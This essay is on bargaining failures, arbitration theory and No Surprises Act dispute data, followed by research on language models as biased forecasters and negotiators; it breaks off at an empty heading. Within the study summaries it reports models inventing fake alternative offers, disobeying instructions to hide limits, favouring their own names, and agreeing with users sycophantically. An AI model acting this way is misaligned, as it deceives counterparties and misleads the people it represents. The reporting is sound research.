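Uncertainty about the arbitrator's award helps the parties settle only when they share it. If it lets each side form its own hopeful forecast, it makes settlement harder. For example, if the union expects $53,000 and the city expects $47,000, then at the original spread of possible awards the union wants at least $51,000 and the city will pay at most $49,000, so no figure is acceptable to both.

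Conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may impose any settlement, can also discourage concessions. If arbitrators tend to split the difference, a union asking for $70,000 against an offer of $40,000 will get $55,000. If it comes down to $60,000 before the hearing, it will get $50,000. Every dollar it concedes in the talks costs it fifty cents in the award, so both sides do better to stay far apart. Economists call this the chilling effect. It is hard to detect, because an award halfway between two offers doesn't prove that the arbitrator split the difference. The parties may have placed their offers on either side of the award they expected.

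### Farber's final-offer model

In 1966 the economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as a remedy, in which the arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' last offers. An unreasonable offer is likely to lose, and Stevens hoped that fear of losing would bring the sides close enough to settle on their own.

Henry Farber showed in 1980 that the offers need not meet. Take the same arbitrator, whose idea of a fair salary follows a bell curve with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000, and who picks whichever offer is closer to it. Call the city's offer *a* and the union's *b*. The arbitrator picks the city's offer when the fair salary falls below the midpoint of the two. Let F be the chance of that and f the height of the bell curve at the midpoint. The average award is

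a × F + b × (1 − F)

If the union raises its demand by a dollar, it gains a dollar whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F. But the midpoint also rises by fifty cents, which lowers its chance of winning by f/2 and costs it the whole gap, b − a, each time. The union stops raising its demand when these balance, and the city's reasoning is the mirror image:

1 − F = (b − a) × f / 2

F = (b − a) × f / 2

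The right-hand sides are the same, so F must equal one half and the midpoint must be $50,000. The gap is then 1/f, which for a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations, or $25,000. The city therefore offers about $37,500 and the union asks for about $62,500. The table shows what happens to the union if it asks for any other amount while the city stays at $37,500.

| Union's final offer | Chance that the arbitrator picks it | Average award |
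|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 73% | $46,700 |
| $55,000 | 65% | $48,800 |
| $62,500 | 50% | $50,000 |
| $70,000 | 35% | $49,000 |
| $80,000 | 19% | $45,600 |

In final-offer arbitration, a union that asks for exactly what the arbitrator is likely to think fair wins almost three times in four, but on average it ends up with less than if it had asked for more. The two sides' offers move closer only if the arbitrator becomes more predictable. If the arbitrator's view of a fair award had a standard deviation of $5,000, the offers would be about $12,500 apart.

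Final-offer arbitration may still encourage agreement by making the award riskier, though not by bringing the parties' offers together. The award is now either $37,500 or $62,500, a spread of $12,500 around the average, compared with $10,000 under the conventional rule. A side that would give up $2,000 to avoid the risk of conventional arbitration would give up about $3,100 to avoid the risk of final-offer arbitration, so the bargaining range widens from $4,000 to about $6,300. Cautious parties would also make safer offers, which would undo part of that widening. On this reasoning, final-offer arbitration should produce somewhat fewer disputes.

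### Dispute rates in the laboratory and the field

In the best-known experiment, the dispute rate was at least as high under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. That experiment, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie, Farber et al., 1990), had people bargain under different arbitration rules. The researchers drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution under every rule, so no rule started out more uncertain than another.

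Two other findings fit the theory better. Disputes were rarer when they cost more money and, under conventional arbitration, when the awards varied more. The second finding suggests that the negotiators disliked risk, which makes the failure of the final-offer rule more surprising. The rule may have failed because people can easily see from a list of past awards what to expect under conventional arbitration, but have to work out for themselves how likely a final offer is to win. They may then overrate their chances, or not notice how risky the final-offer rule is.

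Supporters of final-offer arbitration usually cite Major League Baseball, which has used it to settle some players' salaries since 1974. Most players who file for arbitration reach a deal before the hearing. This is weak evidence for the rule, because baseball has no comparable players bargaining under conventional arbitration. Its negotiators also have unusually good information, because anyone can look up a player's record and what similar players earn.

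### Agents and habits

*Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* covers all 18 years in which New Jersey used final-offer arbitration for police and firefighters' wages. Ashenfelter and Dahl found that the parties made more successful offers when they hired an expert agent. An agent might have helped by talking a client out of an overconfident offer or by persuading the arbitrator. In the early years, there were signs that agents did curb overconfidence. Later, almost every party had an agent, and the agents served mainly to persuade the arbitrator.

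Once both sides have hired an agent, the agents' effects largely cancel out. Suppose the two offers differ by $100,000 over the life of a contract and an agent costs $10,000. If neither side hires one, each wins half the time. If only the union does, and its chance of winning rises to 65%, it gains $15,000 on average for its $10,000. If the city then hires one too, the odds return to 50% and each side is $10,000 worse off than at the start, but neither can safely stop while the other continues. Lawyers who meet the same opponents year after year might cooperate where their clients would not, an argument that Sadka and colleagues trace to Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin. In New Jersey, the opposite seems to have happened in the long run.

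Critics of arbitration also worry that parties get used to it, which economists call the narcotic effect. A council that has let an arbitrator impose a raise can tell voters that it had no choice, and may prefer that to agreeing to one itself next time. But parties that used arbitration last time can be more likely to use it again without any habit, because some parties use it more often than others. Suppose half of all towns go to arbitration in 80% of their negotiations and half in 20%, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The chance of arbitration is then 68% after an arbitration and 32% after a settlement. To find a real habit, researchers would have to follow the same pairs of parties through many rounds, as Card did with strikes.

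### Out-of-network medical bills

The largest final-offer system now operating in the United States deals with medical bills. Under the No Surprises Act, patients no longer pay the surprise part of a bill from a doctor outside their insurer's network. The doctor or hospital must agree on a price with the insurer, and if they fail, either side can take the dispute to an arbitrator, who picks one of their two offers. Providers and insurers have done so since April 2022. Between July and December 2025 they started 1,372,563 disputes, 16% more than in the previous six months, according to the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from CMS, the federal health agency that runs the system.

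Very few disputes seem to settle once they reach arbitration. Arbitrators closed 1,449,900 disputes in those six months and decided 1,145,039 of them (79%). They found about 19% of disputes ineligible. If that share refers to closed disputes, only about 2% are left for settlements, withdrawals and paperwork failures. No one publishes how many bills the two sides agreed on beforehand, so the overall dispute rate is unknown. But once a dispute is in arbitration, the prospect of a winner-takes-all decision has not pushed the parties to settle as hoped.

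Doctors, hospitals and air ambulances won about 85% of the decisions. In 17% of all decisions, one side won by default because the other had not made an offer or paid its fees. Excluding those cases, the providers still won 84%, whereas in Farber's example each side wins half the time. If arbitrators' views of a fair price follow a bell curve, an 84% win rate means that the midpoint between the two offers is about one standard deviation below the average view.

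One reason is that insurers' offers often start from a benchmark called the qualifying payment amount, roughly what they pay doctors in their network, while providers' offers often start from past payments, both in and out of network. In 87% of decisions, the winning offer was above the benchmark. For surgery, the median winning offer rose from about 3 times the benchmark in early 2023 to about 13 times in late 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis*.

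Another reason is that providers choose which bills to dispute and can leave out the ones they expect to lose. Insurers began only 131 of the 1.19 million disputes in the first half of 2025, according to Becker's *Providers won 88% of No Surprises IDR determinations in early 2025*.

Both sides can see these figures, so the Hicks puzzle arises again. An insurer that loses five times out of six could offer more in the negotiation and save the fees. It may refuse because a generous price for one practice would become the starting point for many others and for its network contracts. The other side also faces repeated disputes, since ten companies or their representatives started 66% of them in late 2025. When the same few parties meet over thousands of small bills, contesting one bill costs little compared with conceding a price that would affect the rest.

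A rule issued in June 2026 will further cut the government's fee for arbitrating a payment dispute, from $115 to $15 per side, according to HME News' *CMS finalizes changes to dispute resolution process*. Leaving aside the arbitrator's own charge, a doctor with an 85% chance of winning needed at least $135 of extra payment to make a dispute worthwhile, and will now need about $18. The laboratory result on costs suggests that more disputes will follow. The rule also makes it easier to combine many claims into one case, which could reduce the number of cases even if the two sides agree no more often.

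## Whether language models overrate the side they are given

The printed forecasts in Mexico City came from statistical models that represented neither party. A language model can forecast a case too, but a litigant may ask it to act as his representative, and its forecast may then be biased in his favor.

Two stages of training could lead a language model to overrate the side it is given. Developers first train it to predict the next words in a large collection of human text, which includes legal briefs, opinion columns and union leaflets by people committed to one side. If plaintiffs' lawyers usually write hopeful forecasts, a model that predicts their writing well will write hopeful forecasts too. Developers then adjust the model, using examples of instructions carried out well and people's ratings of its answers, until it does roughly what users ask. This could add to the bias if raters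 prefer confident answers, or answers that please them.

On the other hand, a model has no wages, fee or reputation at stake. Unlike a lawyer, it can also read the same file afresh in separate sessions, representing the plaintiff in one, the defendant in another and neither in a third. If it forecasts an award of $50,000 when representing the plaintiff and $36,000 when representing the defendant, the user can see that the change of role moved the forecast by $14,000. The average, $43,000, is a better forecast than either if the two errors are about the same size.

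### Debates against an equal opponent

For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions, and later had each model debate a copy of itself. The models were GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen-Max, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's chat model and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. All of them date from mid-2024 to spring 2025 and are now old.

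Each debate had three rounds of speeches. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. It gave the first figure before seeing the opponent's case. The last two columns of the table apply the average figures to the $100,000 claim with costs of $15,000 a side, as if the debaters were the litigants.

| Opponent | Stated chance at the start | Stated chance at the end | Room to settle at the start | Room to settle at the end |
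|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | none | none |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | $1,800 | none |
| A copy, with the odds given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | $30,000 | $15,800 |

When different models debated each other, the two sides' opening estimates of their chances of winning added up to 146%, almost the same as the 147% for workers and employers' lawyers in Mexico City. By the end, both sides put their chances above 75% in 61.7% of these debates.

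We can tell that these forecasts were biased without knowing who won. One side wins each debate, so forecasts that are right on average must average 50% across the two sides, whatever each side knows. Private information therefore cannot explain the bias. The 50% average holds even though the panel of models acting as judges gave the side opposing the motion about 70% of the wins, because well-calibrated opponents would have said 70% and supporters 30%.

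The rise during the debate is harder to interpret. At each stage a model had seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's, so its opponent had not yet answered its latest points. A careful forecaster would allow for that, since the opponent was in the same position.

College debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' answers varied much more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points against about 8 for models facing a different model. Average confidence also differed between models, and against a copy of itself, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave an average opening estimate of 43%, while the small DeepSeek-R1 gave 77%. When the instructions gave the odds as 50%, o3-mini's opening estimate was exactly 50% every time, but it may only have been repeating that number.

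A remedy similar to listing the weaknesses of one's own case had a partial effect. When each model was told to consider why either side could win, the stated chance of winning rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. Two litigants who each put their chances at 70% still have no room to settle the $100,000 claim. The instruction mostly kept the models' estimates from rising, whereas listing weaknesses removed most of the bias among students in the 1997 motorcycle experiment.

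### Overconfidence without a side

The debates show that models overrate their chances, but they don't show that being given a side is the cause. A model might assign a high probability to almost any success, its own or someone else's. Prasad and Nguyen note that 73% is close to what people tend to mean by "likely."

Programming tasks help separate the two, because tests can check whether the work succeeded and the forecaster represents no party. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 such tasks. One copy of a model wrote a change to a program, and another copy reviewed it and estimated the probability that it worked.

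| Model | Average forecast after review | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These gaps are larger than those in the debates, where a 73% forecast was about 23 points too high. The three models were not assigned a side, so much of the debaters' overconfidence could be a general tendency unrelated to the side they were given.

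Confidence can also fall as a task goes on. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%. It fell about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop gave users little help in predicting which tasks would succeed.

Asking the reviewer to look for faults lowered the forecasts and made them more accurate. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points for changes that worked and 12 for those that failed, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would have worked as well. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for the changes that failed, which suggests that these models found real faults, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

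Debate also does little to make a model's confidence a better sign that it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), several copies of a model discussed whether claims were supported by evidence. Their confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first and at only 0.10 with being right. *CRAwDAD* (2025), which had pairs of models debate questions of cause and effect, reports that a model defending its answer did not become less confident after criticism, but the debates did correct a first speaker's confident mistake in 577 cases. The models in these studies could agree in the end, which advocates for opposing clients usually can't do, so the results are only a rough guide to what two legal representatives would do.

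### Forecasts of lawsuits

A computer forecast made for neither side can be accurate about some lawsuits. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a model trained on earlier cases that forecast whether later ones would end in a win, a loss or a settlement, using only documents filed before the outcome. It was right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about 5% of documents received such a forecast. A lawyer who claims to be nearly certain about most cases is therefore probably overconfident, unless they know a good deal that is not in the file.

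There is no comparison with forecasts of the same cases by a model that represents one side. Recent courtroom simulations assign models a side but do not ask them to predict the outcome. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 Chinese civil cases through a simulated trial in which one model acted as judge and others as plaintiff and defendant. It scored the model judge's decisions against the real judgments but collected no forecasts from the parties.

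*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) shows how far a one-sided representative can move another model's decision. On one set of criminal cases, adding a model acting as defence lawyer cut the share of innocent defendants wrongly predicted to be found guilty from 38.8% to 23.2%, but raised wrong predictions of "not guilty" from 2.0% to 21.6%. When the lawyer was added to a different prediction system, that system cleared 99.6% of the guilty. These figures measure the lawyer's influence on the verdict. They don't show whether the lawyer overrated its side's chances, because it could have made the same arguments with or without an optimistic forecast.

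### Whether a role changes a model's judgment

A language model seems able to write a good case for a position it would not give if asked neutrally, so a one-sided argument is poor evidence that the model's forecast favours the same side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared models' arguments for positions that matched or contradicted their earlier answers. It reports that models were more persuasive to a judge when the position matched. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, a model acting as judge rated the arguments for contradicting positions as clearer and better supported.

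The role a model is given can still affect its answers on unrelated tasks. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) had models answer reasoning questions in the roles of different kinds of people. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average in the role of a physically disabled person than in the role of an able-bodied one. The instruction seems to have made the model apply a stereotype from human text. The same kind of transfer could make a model in the role of a plaintiff expect to win.

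Language models seem to show little human-like motivated reasoning when they aren't given a role. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments in which people had changed their opinions to fit their party's position or other pressures. They tested ten models without giving them a party or personality, and found no strong match with the human pattern in any of them. Several models also left too many questions unanswered for a comparison. Because the models had no assigned party to favor, these results are weak evidence about how a model would behave when given a client. Pate and colleagues cite other studies in which models assigned a political affiliation, or an occupation and a goal, did show something like motivated reasoning.

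The clearest evidence that an assigned identity can create a preference comes from a word game. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and asked it to put one of the names beside each word. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of the pairings. GPT-4o showed almost no preference when the researchers used it through a programming interface that did not supply its name.

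That accident allowed an experiment with assigned identities. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of pairings when the instructions said it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when they said it was Gemini. Its preference followed the label, much as law students' forecasts follow the side they draw. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, becoming nearly neutral between itself and GPT when the instructions called it GPT. Telling it to be unbiased did not remove its preference, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence against mere role-playing. But the instruction to be neutral may be weaker than the one that gives the name. The task also involved pairing names with pleasant words, which requires no weighing of evidence.

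Models' preferences vary more when they judge actual work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than those by other models, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. GPT's changes succeeded more often, so both differences may be partly deserved.

### Fair shares when the model is a recipient

To test whether a model's sense of fairness is self-serving, researchers have to compare how it judges the same division as a recipient and as an outsider. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide some goods among a few people, first as an outsider and then as one of the recipients. All four models' answers changed significantly, unlike people's answers in the original experiment, but not always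 in the model's own favour. When the researchers put the models in the place of different recipients, some answers favoured the model and others sacrificed its share to benefit someone else.

The mixed result is evidence against the idea that models simply copy human self-interest, because these people showed no such bias. It also shows that a model's judgment of what is fair can depend on its role even when the role doesn't make it favor its own side.

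*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. The models and 150 people answered the same questions about dividing ten items among four pirates. In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and his share at $73, which is more than a quarter, although he may still prefer another pirate's bundle. Across the questions that asked whether the share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30%.

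People and GPT-5.6-Terra were much closer when asked whether to keep their share or swap it for another pirate's. People kept theirs 31% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26%. People often called a share acceptable when they would gladly have swapped it, while GPT-5.6-Terra applied nearly the same standard to both questions. A substantial fraction of the people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

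Han and colleagues did not ask the models to judge the same shares as outsiders, so models that demand more for themselves may be self-serving or may have a strict standard that would lead them to reject those shares on anyone's behalf. The difference matters for settlement because hiding which side a model is on would correct a self-serving standard but would not change a strict one.

### Hiding the side from the model

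Telling people to ignore information that biases them rarely works, and it does not work well with language models either. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model on 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the description left out the applicant's race and gender.

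Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log odds of answering yes by an average of 3.85 from its blind answer, the one it gave without those details. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the average shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. Both prompts reduced the average favouritism between groups, but they made individual decisions less like the blind ones.

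The method that worked was giving the model the answer of a copy that had never seen the details. Both models mostly adopted the blind copy's decision. They could also send questions to such a copy themselves, but GPT-4.1 did so in only about a quarter to a third of the cases where it was told to disregard race and gender. The Qwen model usually left a "he" or "she" in its questions, which revealed the gender.

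Christian and Mazor hid race, gender and the user's opinions, but not which party the model represented. Their method could easily be adapted to hide that too. A model working for a plaintiff could send the case file to a copy that has no client, ask for the likely award, and compare the answer with its own. The copy's forecast could still be skewed if the file is one-sided, for example if it contains the plaintiff's medical report but not the defendant's. The user may also reveal the side by asking how much "we" will win, and a model that tends to agree with its user could then favor that side even if it wasn't assigned one.

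### The role experiment for models

In the experiment with people, some learned their role before reading the case and others learned it after. No published study appears to have repeated this with language models. The debates come closest, but each model knew its side from the beginning and nobody measured a neutral forecast.

To run a version of the experiment on language models, researchers would give each model a case file and ask it to predict the judge's award, name a settlement it considers fair and weigh each argument on a fixed list. The models should estimate the same quantity, in dollars, in every session. If each side instead estimates its own chance of winning, a model that tends to state high percentages on any question will look biased towards its client.

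The order of events would then vary between sessions. The table gives invented figures for the average gap between the forecasts of a model representing the plaintiff and one representing the defendant, under two explanations. In the first, the model only says what an advocate would say while it has the role. In the second, the role distorts how the model takes in the evidence, as it seems to in people.

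| Order of events | Gap if the model only obeys the role | Gap if the role distorts its reading |
|---|---|---|
| Role, file, forecast | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| File, role, forecast | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Role, file, release from the role, forecast | none | $20,000 |

Unlike the people in the human experiment, a model in the second row would have no earlier forecast to stick to. It processes text in order, so a role given after the file can't affect its first reading. But the whole file remains available when the model writes its forecast, so the role could still distort how it uses the evidence, and the first two rows would then look alike. The last row is the better test. If the gap persists after the role ends, as the law students' bias did, it is hard to explain as obedience, provided the instructions also ask for an accurate forecast.

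Even that result would not show that the bias came from human text, because the later adjustment could have produced it. Researchers would need to run the same sessions on a version of the model that has only learned to predict text, for example by having it complete a lawyer's private memo on the case. A similar gap in that version would suggest that the model inherited the bias from human writing, while a gap only in the finished model would suggest that the bias came from the instructions and ratings.

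The Texas motorcycle case would be a poor test case, since a model's training data may include the experiment and the judge's $30,560 award. Chen and colleagues prepared 100 cases with both parties' statements, the evidence and a real judgment, though the training data may include some of those too. The number of cases matters more than the number of runs, because running one case a thousand times would measure the gap for that case very precisely but reveal little about the gap in other cases.

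## Whether language-model negotiators fail to agree for human reasons

A biased forecast can do more harm if the same model also does the bargaining. A language-model negotiator makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or an organisation. Walmart already uses them to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). In experiments, recent models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible. They more often err by accepting poor terms than by rejecting good ones.

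### How often models agree, and on what terms

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain over a price against a computer program. The program had a secret limit and followed fixed rules for conceding, accepting and walking away. Each model played 1,800 games, of which 1,200 had a bargaining range. In the other 600, the right result was no deal.

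The table gives the results for six models and for a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. The last column applies the scores to the used car from the first section, with its $2,000 bargaining range, and counts a failure to agree as zero.

| Negotiator | Possible deals closed | Average gain on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | $1,388 |
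| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | $1,320 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | $1,278 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | $1,212 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | $1,044 |
| Simple rule | 99.9% | $774 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | $378 |

A negotiator can close nearly every deal by giving in, as the simple rule does, so a high deal rate is weak evidence of skill. GPT-4o mini, by far the oldest model in the test, was the only one of the 13 that often failed to agree. Newer models did not always get better prices. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, earned slightly less than its predecessor. In the games with no bargaining range, the 13 models made only one deal in total.

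Weaker models accept losing deals when the arithmetic is harder. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time. But in 19.2% of negotiations between models of the weakest tier, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. That happened in 0.6% of cases in the middle tier and never in the top tier. The weakest tier's deal rate therefore includes many negotiations that should have ended without a deal.

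Older models agreed less often. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Gemini 1.5 models as buyers in nine simulated markets. Average deal rates ranged from 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 88.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal only 80% of the time but had the best average score on a measure that combines the price with how well the purchase matched what the buyer wanted.

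Language models can also accept a result outwardly without being persuaded. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report this pattern of "surface-level consensus" in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, in which models played the parties and the mediator in 330 Chinese civil disputes.

### Conceding and holding firm

Some studies describe language models as too ready to concede, and others describe them as rigid. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a statistical program written for the game. Groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. The people kept their gains in real money.

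The statistical programs made demanding offers that were often refused, yet they captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains. In the version with three colours, people captured 59% and the language models up to 62%. People offered fairer-looking trades that others often turned down. The models made cautious offers that left the other player a good deal and were usually accepted. Every group consisted of a single kind of player, so whatever a model gave up went to a copy of itself and didn't reduce the group's total gains. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would lose by making the same offers to one of the more demanding programs.

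Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested four small OpenAI models on a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier experiment. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People agreed on a median price of $230,000, halfway between these limits. When GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o mini played both sides, the median was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. With all four models, buyers opened at $225,000, and sellers often revealed their minimum early, although they were told not to.

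Shah and colleagues then gave one side better or worse alternatives and more or less time. A seller with a good alternative should get a higher price than a desperate one. But when the models also had details of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4o mini sold at a median of $225,000 whether it was desperate or had a good alternative, and GPT-4.1 nano sold at a median of $235,000 in both cases. A model can therefore be both yielding and rigid if it concedes to the same end of the price range whatever its bargaining position.

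Larger models have their own bargaining tendencies. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six models in a sale where the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead in both roles. Liang and Xu found that when a model bargained with itself, the buyer got about 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

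In the study by Ríos and colleagues, the correlation between opening offers and final prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers with different costs tended to open at the same round figures, such as 50. First offers also sway people. But in one of Oh and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-4o mini, as a buyer, offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480, which people rarely do.

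### A market with real goods

All of these deals were imaginary for the models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which models traded real possessions. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained on the employees' behalf for a week and could close deals without approval. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Most items went unsold, but the records don't show how many of those had a willing buyer at a price the owner would have taken, so the number of impasses is unknown.

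The employees exchanged goods only for deals made in a market where every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. People with Opus completed about two more deals, and items sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus sold them, compared with a median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the middle. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their purchases and sales under Haiku. People may not notice when a weak agent loses them money, though they would easily notice a strike or a trial.

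### Private information (partly tested)

To test whether an explanation of why people fail to agree also applies to language models, an experiment has to change the suspected cause and measure whether bargaining fails more or less often. An explanation is partly tested if experiments have measured only beliefs, prices or delays, and untested if none of the experiments covered here has measured even those, although others may have.

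People hide their limits because the other side would exploit them. The small models in the house sale often revealed theirs, which removes one cause of impasse but lets the opponent take the gains. Models can also mislead, and in the same study o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

If private information caused the failures, models should do better when the experimenter reveals it. Zhang and colleagues told each model the program's true limit, how urgently the program wanted a deal and how tough it was. For GPT-4o mini, this closed almost none of the gap between its earnings and those of a near-ideal strategy. Its many failed deals therefore had another cause, probably that it could not act well on what it knew. Claude Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap once it had the facts. But it had already been reaching 98% of the possible deals without them,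 so nearly all of its improvement must have come from better prices. For a capable model, then, private information lowered earnings but seldom prevented agreement.

Even when language models reach agreement, they may take longer than necessary. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, models took an average of 2.98 rounds, while ideal bargainers with the same private information would have taken 1.25. Under the instructions, a deal lost value with each round of delay. If it loses 10% per round, for example, a deal signed in the third round is worth 81% of one signed in the first. Depending on the rate, delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

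In the human theory, a firm accepts delay to prove that it is poor. The models delayed far longer than that would require. The strongest models took the longest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest, and found better contracts. Liang and Xu think the models were searching for good terms by trial and error, which is more like working through the figures than testing an employer's claims, as a union does.

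### Optimism and self-serving fairness (partly tested)

Models overrate their chances of winning debates, and their judgments of a fair share can change with their role. But none of the bargaining experiments recorded a model's forecast or its view of a fair price before the talks and compared it with what happened. A model could be as optimistic as a litigant in Mexico City and still settle if it has a strong tendency to agree.

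### Fixed-pie perception (tested)

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models miss trades because they misread the other side. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model from 2025, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to one side, both or neither, and ran each version 100 times. They also ran the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

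In the table, 0 means that a side did no better than its reservation value, and 1 means that it got its ideal contract. The two sides' permitted terms overlapped, so a deal was always possible and every failure to agree was an impasse.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
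| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The language-model negotiators understood each other. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of what an informed buyer wrote in its reasoning about the seller's main priorities was right. But a seller that knew what the buyer wanted usually conceded it without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded the model or the interior did not get a higher price.

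The landowner and the hotel owner from the earlier example show how this can happen. If they split both issues down the middle, each gains $40,000. Suppose the landowner learns that the hotel owner needs the land now, agrees to that at once, and then splits the pollution risk. The hotel owner gains $70,000 and the landowner $30,000. The total rises from $80,000 to $100,000, but the landowner, who had the information, is worse off. The landowner would have gained $60,000 by asking the hotel owner to take the whole pollution risk in exchange.

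Unlike a person with a fixed-pie perception, Qwen3 could identify what the other side wanted. It still failed to make the exchange, so correcting its beliefs helped only a little. Cosentino and colleagues also made the models write down what to give and what to request in return before each offer. The share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 runs each that increase could be chance, and the contracts they signed were no more efficient. Pairs in which neither side had any information failed 13% of the time in the first experiment and 5% in the second, so the 22% failure rate for informed sellers is also uncertain.

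### Reactive devaluation (untested)

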